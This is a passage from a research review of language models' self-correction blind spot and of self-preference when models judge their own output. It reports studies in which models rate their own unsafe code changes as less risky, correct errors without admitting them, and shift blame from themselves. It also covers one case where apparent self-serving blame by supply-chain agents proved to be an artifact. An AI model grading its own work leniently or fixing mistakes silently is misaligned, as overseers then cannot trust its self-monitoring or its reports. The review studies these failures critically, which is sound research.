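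More than 98% of the training samples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of reconsidering rather than better arithmetic. A control run suggested that the corrections in the samples account for a large share of the effect. But the control data still contained passages that rule out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is similar to correcting a mistake.

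LoRA worked here but not in Ye and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because Llama's pretraining text already included some people correcting themselves.

It is less clear how much the fine-tuning would help with a model's own mistakes. Wu and colleagues trained models on inserted errors and found that the models recognised naturally made errors much less often. Tsui trained on a reasoning model's natural working but tested on errors that came from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues see the mismatch between inserted and natural errors as one reason reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts, has produced self-correction more effectively.

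### "Wait" and the direction for conversational role

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without any training. The same word had already helped partly pretrained models recover from planted errors. "Wait" keeps the model from ending its turn, and in ordinary text it often comes before an objection. On the simple questions, models did slightly better when "Wait" followed the error in their own turn than when the error was in the user's turn.

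But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it cannot measure how many correct answers would become wrong if "Wait" were added. A developer who added "Wait" to every answer would need to know that number.

Tsui also looked for the effect of role inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The wording of the error is the same in both trials, so subtracting the model's activations in one from those in the other removes much of what relates to the error itself. Averaging these differences over *N* items gives what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction:

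$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{internal}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{external}}\right)$$

*h* is the activation at the last token of the error, written as a list of numbers. From the middle layers onwards, directions computed from different datasets resembled each other more than chance would predict.

If *d* represents role, subtracting a multiple of it during an internal trial should make the model respond more as if the user had made the error. Tsui did this at one token and one layer. On the GSM8K problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8% with a multiple of 3 and to 31.4% with a multiple of 5, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's turn. Qwen's rose from 19.0% to 60.8% with a multiple of 5, compared with 89.5%. Subtracting a random direction of the same length had almost no effect on either model on these problems. With the larger multiple, steering closed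 about half of the gap between the two positions for Llama and about three fifths for Qwen.

The direction came from the GSM8K problems but also worked on the other datasets, except for Qwen on the simple questions, where the blind spot was only 18% and left little to correct. Too much steering could shrink the gain. On the simple questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 48.6% with a steering multiple of 3 but only to 27.3% with a multiple of 5.

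With the larger multiple, Llama sometimes produced the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own words were a message to answer. The direction may therefore represent the end of a message at least as much as who wrote it. Steering confirms that the difference between the two positions affects correction, but, like the paired trials, it leaves unclear what that difference is.

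"Wait" seems to work differently from steering. Tsui measured how far the word moved the activations along the steering direction. The average shift was 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, compared with the multiples of 3 and 5 used in the steering above, and was far too small to explain the improvement. The measurement covers only one layer, so "Wait" and steering could still act through the same mechanism in later layers.

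*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) uses another method to find a direction for role. The researchers had models interpret the same 720 dialogues, on 24 kinds of topic, from the user's perspective and from the assistant's, and took the difference between the average activations. Steering along this direction made the models better at simulating users. The two directions may not be the same, but both experiments suggest that models represent conversational role internally and that changing this representation changes their behavior.

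### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In July 2026, a paper proposed a formal theory of why errors in a model's own output go uncorrected. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe generation as a chain of internal states, each equal to the previous state plus an update:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + f(h_{t-1}, x_{<t})$$

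Here $h_t$ is the state at step *t*, and $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The matrix $J_t$ describes how a small error in one state changes the next state. Multiplying these matrices over all *T* steps gives $F_T$, which describes how an error changes over the whole text. The spectral radius ρ of $F_T$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If $F_T$ is applied repeatedly, errors shrink toward zero when ρ is below 1, and some errors grow when ρ is above 1. The theory also assumes that the matrices $J_t$ are bounded in size and that the largest eigenvalue occurs only once.

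Petrova and Vejsiu derive the prediction that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning pushes ρ above this limit and reinforcement learning brings it below. They also predict that a correction word works when its relative effect on the model's state, κ, exceeds a threshold:

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The reported values of ρ are 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. The theory also covers image and video generators, where the reported results are similar.

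The first problem is that the theory's equation for the states describes a different kind of model from a transformer, the design behind these language models. In a transformer, the running sum goes from layer to layer within one token. One token influences the next through attention and the text itself, not by adding an update to the previous token's state.

The proof also assumes that an error in the prompt arrives as fixed tokens, while the model's own error is a disturbance in its internal state. In Self-Correction Bench, the experimenter supplies both errors as fixed tokens, so this difference is absent from the trials that the theory is meant to explain.

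The threshold for correction words contradicts the rest of the theory. If ρ is 1.31, the threshold is about −0.13, so any word should remove the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous when ρ is 1 or more. They explain the success of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, below the word's κ of about 0.243. But by their first result, a model with a ρ of 0.95 has no blind spot.

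The reported data are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives an average blind spot of 64.5% before any intervention, the same as Tsui's average for 14 models, but the paper's four language models average about 36%. If other researchers confirmed the link between ρ and the blind spot, it would deserve an explanation, but this theory does not provide one. Training data remains the better-supported cause of the blind spot.

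### Reasoning models

If a lack of corrections in the training data causes the blind spot, reasoning models should have a smaller one, and Tsui found that they do. Some had a slightly negative blind spot, meaning that they corrected errors in their own turn more often than errors in the user's. When given an error in their own turn, several reasoning models most often began with "Wait", and phi-4-reasoning-plus did so on 86% of the simple questions.

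Qwen3 provides the clearest comparison because its chat template can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% accuracy with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 86.8%. These results strongly support the argument's second premise, that the skill is available in the weights, but they also show that a model with the skill may not use it.

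A reasoning model with a small blind spot on this benchmark may still miss errors in its own working. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Tsui had found a blind spot close to zero for the 70-billion-weight model on two of the three datasets. Yang and colleagues inserted unhelpful passages into the models' working and let the models continue. Some passages contained a mistaken solution, while others answered a different question, such as one about photosynthesis in the middle of a problem about polynomials.

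When asked whether such an irrelevant passage answered the given question, the larger models were almost always right. When the same passage appeared in their own reasoning, they usually failed to return to the question. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures after short irrelevant passages. In 28, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. In 29, it rechecked something, but only a step within the wrong problem, not whether it was solving the right one.

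Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Ending the passage with "But wait, let me think again" helped much more after mistaken solutions, adding 15 to 34 points. The models still reached at most about half the accuracy they had without the inserted passage.

This comparison is looser than Tsui's, because classifying a passage is easier than abandoning it and then solving the problem. The models were also poor at recognising mistaken solutions when asked, so their failure to recover from those passages may have little to do with whose text it was. The irrelevant passages provide better evidence, because the models could clearly recognise them as irrelevant.

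### Correct answers without an admission of error

A model can also correct an error without mentioning it. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, published in June 2026, separately measures whether a model answers correctly and whether it admits the error. Chen and colleagues let a model work on a problem, inserted a false claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 into its thoughts, and kept only the problems where it continued without objecting. They then asked it to check its reasoning and point out any wrong result before answering.

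In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's thoughts. In the other versions, the researchers added an identical copy in a user's message, a calculator's output or a block of stored memory. A judge model counted a reply as a correction only if it explicitly rejected the claim. The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems each. In ten of the combinations, at least one external copy raised the correction rate by a statistically significant amount. The largest increase in each of those ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

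All versions ended with the same request, so the model always replied in a new turn, which removes a difference that Tsui's trials could not. Repeating the claim might have helped simply by drawing attention to it, so Chen and colleagues also repeated it inside Qwen2.5-72B's thoughts. Explicit correction rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, compared with 70.0% when the copy was in stored memory.

The word "memory" seems to contribute more to the 70.0% than the system role does. The memory version used a system message with the claim inside a tag labelled "memory". When the researchers replaced the label with a nonsense word, the rate fell to 30.0%, slightly below the 33.3% they got by putting the claim in plain brackets with no role. The user's message had no such label and still raised the rate, to 43.3% for Qwen and from zero to 60.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, so at least some of the effect probably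 comes from role.

The results look different when the measure is whether the final answer is correct.

| Where the false claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B rejects the claim (%) | Qwen2.5-72B answers correctly (%) | Llama 3.3 70B rejects the claim (%) | Llama 3.3 70B answers correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own thoughts only | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
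| Also in a calculator's output | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Also in stored memory | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

Llama never rejected the claim in its own thoughts, but it still answered 70% of the problems correctly by working out the right result again. Both models were more likely to point out the error when the claim appeared outside their own thoughts, but none of the differences in correct answers was statistically significant.

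Silent recovery does not account for Tsui's result, because Self-Correction Bench counts any correct final answer as a correction. But it changes what a failure to self-correct means in studies that count only explicit admissions. The fourth premise now has two parts. When someone asks for an audit, these models often redo the calculation, but they seldom object to the error as a tutor would with a pupil.

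Whether a silent correction matters depends on whether anyone has already acted on the mistake. Changing 92 to 102 without comment is enough for a person who only wants to know the number of chairs. But if an agent ordered 92 chairs two steps earlier, a correct total at the end does not fix the order, and a supervisor who searches the agent's messages for reported errors will not find this one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models lack "addressability", the ability to treat a claim in their own thoughts as a separate object they can name and reject. When the researchers gave Qwen a general warning that its previous thoughts or intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, it rejected the claim in at most 3.3% of cases. Asking it to restate and verify each intermediate result raised the rate to only 23.3%.

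Part of the effect has a more ordinary explanation. A user's message containing only "5 × 16 = 96" calls for a reply about that claim, whereas someone working alone can just write the right number. The wording of the audit also mattered. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen to point out wrong values "by name", its baseline rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and the memory version reached only 40.0%. With 30 problems, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the silence comes from how the model interprets the request.

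Chen and colleagues also disagree with Tsui about whether "Wait" matters, but the two experiments do not conflict, because they put the word in different turns. Tsui put it in the model's own turn, where it keeps the model from stopping and makes an objection a likely continuation. Chen and colleagues put it at the start of the user's message, where it does neither. They found no advantage over leaving it out, so they consider the word incidental.

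Even without an external copy of the claim, most of the reasoning models in the study often rejected it. DeepSeek-R1 did so in every trial, though there were only 57. Qwen3-30B with reasoning on rejected it in 53.3% of cases, and a copy in stored memory raised that rate by 30 percentage points. Reasoning training therefore does not always teach a model to report its errors.

Older models show a similar gap between detecting and correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) collected wrong solutions to school mathematics problems from three such models. Claude 3 Haiku labeled only 10% of its 148 wrong solutions incorrect, but it reached the right answer on 29% when told to verify and correct them. GPT-3.5 labeled 82% of its 168 wrong solutions incorrect and corrected 27%. The 82% may partly reflect a tendency to label solutions incorrect even when they are right,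 since that test included no correct solutions. The two tests also presented authorship differently, because the question about correctness referred to "this solution" while the request for a correction said "your previous solution".

### When models believe the user

*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) finds that instruction-tuned models accepted false information more readily from the user's turn than from the assistant's, so text in the user's turn does not always get more scrutiny. Some models tended to disregard misinformation in a separate assistant turn.

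The two findings are compatible if post-training teaches models to respond to what users write, whether by correcting it or by relying on it. A model can check a user's arithmetic, such as 5 × 16, so it is likely to object to an error. If the user makes a false claim that the model cannot check, the same training may lead the model to accept it.

Instructions about what to trust also affect whether a model accepts an error. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, Chen and colleagues planted a false claim and counted how often the model adopted it in its final answer. The model did so about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own thoughts, but only 3.3% of the time when it was in stored memory. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for stored memory to 70%.

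The 83% figure is hard to reconcile with the model's high rate of silent recovery in the main experiment. The problems and prompts were different, so neither figure is a general rate at which models rely on their own mistakes. Chen and colleagues also did not test how often moving a correct claim to another role makes a model reject it. A developer using relabelling as a safeguard would need to know that rate too.

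### Errors the models really made

Tsui also tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on wrong solutions they had written themselves, because planted errors can't be used to measure how often a model fails to correct a real mistake because it is in the model's own turn. When the solutions were in the models' own turn, accuracy was zero by definition, since these were mistakes the models had not corrected. When the same solutions appeared in the user's turn, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question.

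The 14 models had an average accuracy of between 62% and 91% when errors were planted in the user's turn. The contrast fits the earlier point that models make most of their real mistakes on problems that are hard for them. Excluding the two sources of olympiad-level problems from one collection raised the correction rate there to only between 10.5% and 12.5%.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, because a model may also fail to use relevant knowledge in the external trial. But the figure mixes the effect of role with the effect of a second attempt. The errors are in the sample because the first attempt failed, so any second attempt would correct some of them. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, an independent new attempt will fix about 10% of its wrong answers to that problem, whichever turn they appear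 in. Isolating the effect of role would require giving the model a second attempt in its own turn as well.

The blind spot explains few of the real mistakes that these small models can be shown to leave uncorrected. Larger models have more knowledge to activate, so role could matter more for them, but the test does not include any.

This limits what developers can expect from moving a draft out of the model's own turn. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the draft arrives as external input. The paper hypothesizes that this avoids the blind spot, but it does not measure the blind spot directly. A new session can make the model more likely to object, but it adds no knowledge. Jin and colleagues' medical models still accepted most of their own wrong answers in a new session.

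## Whether models grade their own actions more softly

In the paired trials on the self-correction blind spot, a model could leave an error unmentioned. A model asked for a rating has to respond, but it may still be too generous. The argument's fifth premise is that a model judges its own text as strictly as anyone else's. Researchers can test this by keeping the text the same and changing only its apparent author. Asking a model to choose between its own answer and a rival's is a separate test.

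### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues ran this test in March 2026 with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The task with the clearest right answers used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in software projects. A model wrote a patch, or code change, to fix a problem and rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's tests then showed whether the patch worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that some patches would be plausible but wrong.

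The model rated the patch in three formats. In the fresh-context format, the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, as a proposal with no named author. In the later-turn format, the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one reply.

To measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

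$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would score 0.5. The ratings scored 0.99 in a fresh context, where they put about 1 in 100 pairs in the wrong order. They scored 0.92 in a later turn (about 8 in 100 wrong) and 0.89 in the same turn (about 11 in 100 wrong).

Leniency lowers the AUROC only if it raises some ratings more than others. Suppose two failing patches are rated 3 and 5, and two passing patches 6 and 8. If the model adds 2 points to all four, every passing patch is still rated above every failing one, and the AUROC stays at 1. If it adds 2 points only to the failing patches, the 5 becomes a 7, which is above the 6, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. In the real ratings, failing patches gained more than passing ones, perhaps partly because passing patches were already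 rated near the top of the scale and had less room to rise.

Missing knowledge can't explain the drop, though it could explain many of the errors about medical images. In a fresh context, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. That is very high for judging code without running it, and the drop might be larger or smaller for patches that are harder to judge.

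When Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases but not consistently. They suggest that where it did, this may be because the interaction becomes less on-policy.

In other tasks, models rated the risk of a code change or an action taken with software tools. They often gave lower ratings when the change or action was in their own turn, and occasionally ratings fell from near the top of the scale to zero. Large increases were five to ten times less common than large drops. However, the code task included only changes known to be unsafe, so its results show softer ratings but not whether the models became worse at telling safe changes from unsafe ones.

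### A model's own patches and other models' patches

Softer ratings in the later-turn format need not have anything to do with authorship. The follow-up question might just invite a kinder answer than the request in a fresh context. To check this, Khullar and colleagues calculated the shift in rating for each patch *i*:

$$\Delta(i) = r_{\text{self}}(i) - r_{\text{base}}(i)$$

Here $r_{\text{base}}$ is the rating in a fresh context and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the rating when the patch is in the model's own turn. The researchers had models rate one another's patches in both formats and found that ratings shifted most when the rater had written the patch. If the follow-up format alone raised ratings, Δ would be about the same whoever wrote the patch. Comparing two ratings of the same patch by the same rater also accounts for differences in how lenient raters are and how convincing each author's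 errors are.

Familiarity alone can't explain the result. A model's own patch is equally familiar to it in both formats, so familiarity would raise both ratings equally and leave Δ at zero. The bias seems to appear only when the model wrote the patch and the patch's position in the conversation presents it as the model's own.

The paper's descriptions of these comparisons are inconsistent, though. According to the caption of a plot comparing ratings of on-policy and off-policy code, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. In the text about the same plot, Claude Sonnet 4 is the monitor throughout, with an AUROC of 0.99 for off-policy code in both the later-turn and same-turn formats. If the caption is right, the two conditions differ in which model did the rating as well as in whether it rated its own code, and Claude may simply be less sensitive to the format. Also, according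 to the methods section, the paper gives no same-turn results for off-policy code, but the text includes one.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 does not depend on this comparison, as long as the same model produced the ratings in all three formats. The grid of raters and authors is better evidence that authorship matters, but it has a similar problem. According to an appendix, the rater was told that a different model had written the output, so the wording may have changed as well as the author.

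Results were weaker for fixed texts from elsewhere, and one result is hard to interpret. According to the paper's text, models judging essays about ethical dilemmas more often became kinder when an essay appeared to be their own. But in the accompanying ranking, read according to its caption, seven of ten models became harsher, by up to 2.4 points. The text and the ranking would agree if the caption had the sign backwards.

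If the bias mostly affects errors that a model really made, tests with planted errors will tend to hide it. That could be one reason why *Cross-Context Review* found little difference between reviewing in a fresh session and reviewing once in the original session. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Each type of review received an F1 score, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found. A fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

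These figures exclude one run of single reviews whose records could not be verified. Including it would have made the fresh session's lead over a single review statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

### Saying who wrote it

To test the effect of stating authorship, Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in the user's turn and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average risk ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings fell much further when the model had itself written the patch earlier in the conversation. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from implicit attribution, through the structure of the conversation, and that explicit attribution has little effect.

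In August 2026, Chae and colleagues reported that explicit labels do matter. To avoid differences in writing style, they had ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories. Each model repeatedly picked 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

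For each judge, the researchers paired 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models. The judge had scored the two selections in each pair almost equally when they were unlabelled. It then scored every selection again under both labels, as its own and as another model's. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by an average of 0.43 points compared with labelling it as another model's. The selection's true source had almost no effect (0.02 points), and the labels had about the same effect whether they were true or false.

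All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's, but leniency towards themselves explains only part of the gap. The judges' published averages imply that, compared with no label, the self-label added about 0.15 points and the other-label took away about 0.28. GPT-5.5 hardly changed its scores under the self-label but lowered them under the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores under the self-label and hardly changed them under the other-label.

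The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of wording small because they compare it with the much larger effect of position, while Chae and colleagues made 4,800 labelled judgements, enough to detect a small effect reliably. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by 0.196 points on a ten-point scale, well within the half-point that Khullar and colleagues regard as little change.

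The kind of work being judged probably matters too. No test can show how original a set of story ingredients is, so a judge relies mostly on its impression, which a label can influence. A security hole in a patch exists regardless of who wrote it. The results for research proposals support this explanation only in part, since the self-label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, and so does not simply raise scores across the board. The two papers also tested different generations of models.

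Chae and colleagues always stated authorship in the instructions and never put a selection in an earlier assistant turn, so their results cannot show whether position would have had a larger effect. To settle the question, an experiment would vary position and stated authorship independently on the same material. A model would see its own patch in its own turn, labeled as another model's work, and in the user's turn, labeled as its own.

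Labels that name a model also let its reputation influence the scores. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text. Gemini judged its own text harshly when it was correctly labelled. With this bias, Claude would seem to favour itself as a judge, and Gemini would seem modest. Chae and colleagues used labels without names for this reason.

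Gemma 3 12B changed a visible answer more often when it was told that the answer came from another model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when that choice was hidden. The difference disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

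In a simpler task, Gemma had to choose which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its visible first answer with a wrong one, Gemma usually abandoned that answer, so it was not blindly copying what it saw. The statement about authorship may have mattered more in the latitude questions because Gemma was often unsure of the answer. The experiment also measured whether a model keeps a choice, which authorship may affect differently from a rating of quality.

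### Who gets the blame

Softness can also affect how a model explains a failure. Psychologists use the term actor–observer asymmetry for the tendency to blame circumstances for one's own failures and character for other people's. For example, someone who arrives late blames traffic, while a colleague who was waiting blames that person's laziness. Across studies of people, the asymmetry averages roughly zero, but it does appear for negative events.

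*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu et al., April 2026) tested models for the same pattern. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 short records of failed tasks, half involving a user and an agent and half involving two agents. In each, either side could reasonably take the blame. For example, an agent is asked to "clean up the code", without being told what that means, and deletes functions that look unused. Each model read every record twice, once with instructions saying it was the agent that had done the work, and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. It had to choose whether the failure had an internal cause, meaning the agent was at fault, or an external one.

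The table shows how many of 100 records led each model to change its verdict with its role.

| Model | User and agent: blames the agent only as reviewer | User and agent: blames the agent only as actor | Two agents: blames the agent only as reviewer | Two agents: blames the agent only as actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
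| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

Li and colleagues report that changing the role triggers the asymmetry in over 20% of cases for most models. This holds for all six models on records with two agents, but for only two models on records with a user. Some changes of verdict will be due to chance, since the records are ambiguous by design. Chance should produce changes in both directions, so subtracting the reverse cases gives a fairer measure of how much more often a model blames the agent as a reviewer than as the actor. This difference averages about 15 percentage points for records with a user and 20 for records with two agents.

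Like the judges of story ingredients, these models responded to a statement in words. But besides changing authorship, the instructions made the observer a reviewer, whose job is to find fault. To separate the effects of authorship and role, Li and colleagues would have needed a reviewer who was told that the work was its own. The records also have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show which role judged better. Both roles accepted that something had gone wrong, so blaming a vague request is not the same as rating bad work highly.

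### A self-serving pattern that disappeared

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, September 2026) describes a case in which the raw figures pointed strongly to self-serving judgement, but the effect disappeared with a control. Six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to delivering goods to a shop. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier records. Each agent filed a report and, if it noticed a problem, named the step where it thought the problem had started.

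When three companies shared the six steps, agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini named the right step 13.4% of the time if the fault began in their own company and 44.3% if it began in another. With six companies, the figures were 6.1% and 37.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, with 18.5% and 63.8% for six companies. The agents seemed to be shielding their own companies from blame.

But a fault in an agent's own company also tends to be close to that agent in the chain. An agent at the step where the fault enters sees it in the incoming material, so it blames an earlier agent. GPT-4.1 Mini also tended strongly to blame the first step, naming it in 95% of cases where a required record was missing.

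Such a habit can look like self-protection. Suppose that each of the six steps belongs to a different company, that faults are equally common at the first five steps, and that every agent from the faulty step onwards blames step 1. Five agents judge a fault at their own step, and only the one at step 1 is right (20%). Pairing each fault with each agent further down the chain gives 15 cases, and the agent is right in the five where the fault began at step 1 (33%). The agents seem worse at identifying their own company's faults, even though their answers don't depend on who owns which step.

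Arslan tested this explanation in runs where one company owned the whole chain, so there was no other company to blame. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the fault had entered. For faults entering at the same position, accuracy was nearly the same with three companies as with one. At one position it was 97.7% with one company and 97.6% with three, and at another it was 16.4% and 17.3%.

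The control applies to comparisons between an agent's reports about its own work and its reports about other agents' work. An agent sees its own steps from a different position and with different information than it sees other agents' steps, and either difference can produce a gap that looks like bias. The control does not apply directly to the patch experiments, where the same rater judged the same patch in each format.

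Arslan's main experiment also shows that a judge can too readily accept a conclusion it did not write. A separate model, the auditor, read the agents' reports and tried to locate the fault. For the GPT-4.1 Mini chains, the auditor found the true origin in only 4.1% of cases when no agent had named it. Deleting only the clause that gave each agent's suspected origin raised this to 45.2%. When an agent had named the true origin, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. An assistant often says that its patch works, so a model reviewing the conversation may be deferring to that claim as well as favouring its own work.

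### People judging their own arguments

People can also be stricter with an argument when they think someone else wrote it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, gave people five logic problems with several possible answers and asked them to explain each choice. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. For one of the five problems, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's original one.

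About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the rest, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right answers (66% versus 41% in the first experiment, and 69% versus 43% in the second).

The second experiment also measured how critical people were while writing their arguments. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer while writing. Among those who later missed the swap, 24% abandoned a right answer and 20% abandoned a wrong one, so writing the argument did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The same people could tell them apart when they judged their own arguments presented as a stranger's. Their *d′*, which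 measures this ability, rose from about −0.1 to 0.7, although keeping an answer and accepting an argument are not quite the same decision.

This resembles the result for code, where models also told good work from bad more accurately when it did not appear to be theirs. In both cases, the judge had knowledge that it used less well on its own work. The human experiment shows that people can have this kind of double standard too.

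But Trouche and colleagues changed two things at once. Participants who missed the swap believed both that someone else had written the argument and that it contradicted their own answer. People examine arguments more carefully when they disagree with the conclusion, and the researchers consider disagreement an important part of the effect. Khullar and colleagues' models received no opposing answer. Selection is another problem. People who had answered correctly noticed the swap more often, so those who missed it had given more wrong answers than the group as a whole.

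The causes may also differ in people and models. Trouche and colleagues suggest that it is efficient for people to open a discussion with a weak argument, because the other person will point out what needs improving. A model might have picked up this habit from human writing, but its softer ratings could equally come from post-training that rewards consistency within a conversation. The human experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also relied entirely on what people were told about who wrote the argument, so it is closer to the experiments with labels than to the one that moved a patch within the conversation.

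## When model judges prefer their own outputs

Developers use model judges to rank models, select training data and pick the better of two drafts. The judge's own output is often among the candidates, and the fifth premise then requires the judge to hold it to the same standard as the others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use the term self-preference for a failure to do this, in which a model scores its own outputs higher than other texts that people consider equally good. Most of the dispute about self-preference is over whether the texts are equally good, since a judge may prefer its own answer simply because it is better.

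### Why a raw difference proves nothing

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat the score that judge *J* gives to a response *r* as the response's true quality *Q* plus the judge's bias *b* towards it:

$$S_J(r) \approx Q(r) + b_J(r)$$

A judge has a self-preference if *b* is higher for its own responses than for other models'. The difference between the score a judge gives its own response and the score it gives a rival's reflects both this preference and the gap in quality between the responses. In this made-up example, two judges score responses out of 10.

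| Judge | Quality of own answer | Quality of rival's answer | Score for own answer | Score for rival's answer | Raw difference | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | +2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | −1 | +1 |

A model judge that scores fairly can look biased if its own answer is better than the others. A judge that adds a point to its own answer can still rate it below the others if the answer is poor, which makes the judge look modest.

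Real judges produce the same illusion. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families compare those families' answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own text, so the experiment measures a preference for the judge's family. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, with each tie counting as half a win.

| Family | Own judge's votes for the family (%) | Own judge's votes for the other families (%) | Raw difference | Other judges' votes for the family (%) | Corrected difference |
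|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 46.0 | +16.0 | 54.4 | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 48.6 | +5.7 | 45.9 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 48.6 | +5.6 | 50.9 | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 50.1 | −0.4 | 42.1 | +7.6 |

By the raw difference, Qwen's judge is strongly biased and Yi's is fair. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. The corrected difference keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge, and by that measure Qwen and Yi favour their own families equally. (Rounding explains the small discrepancy in Llama's row.)

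### Recognising one's own summaries

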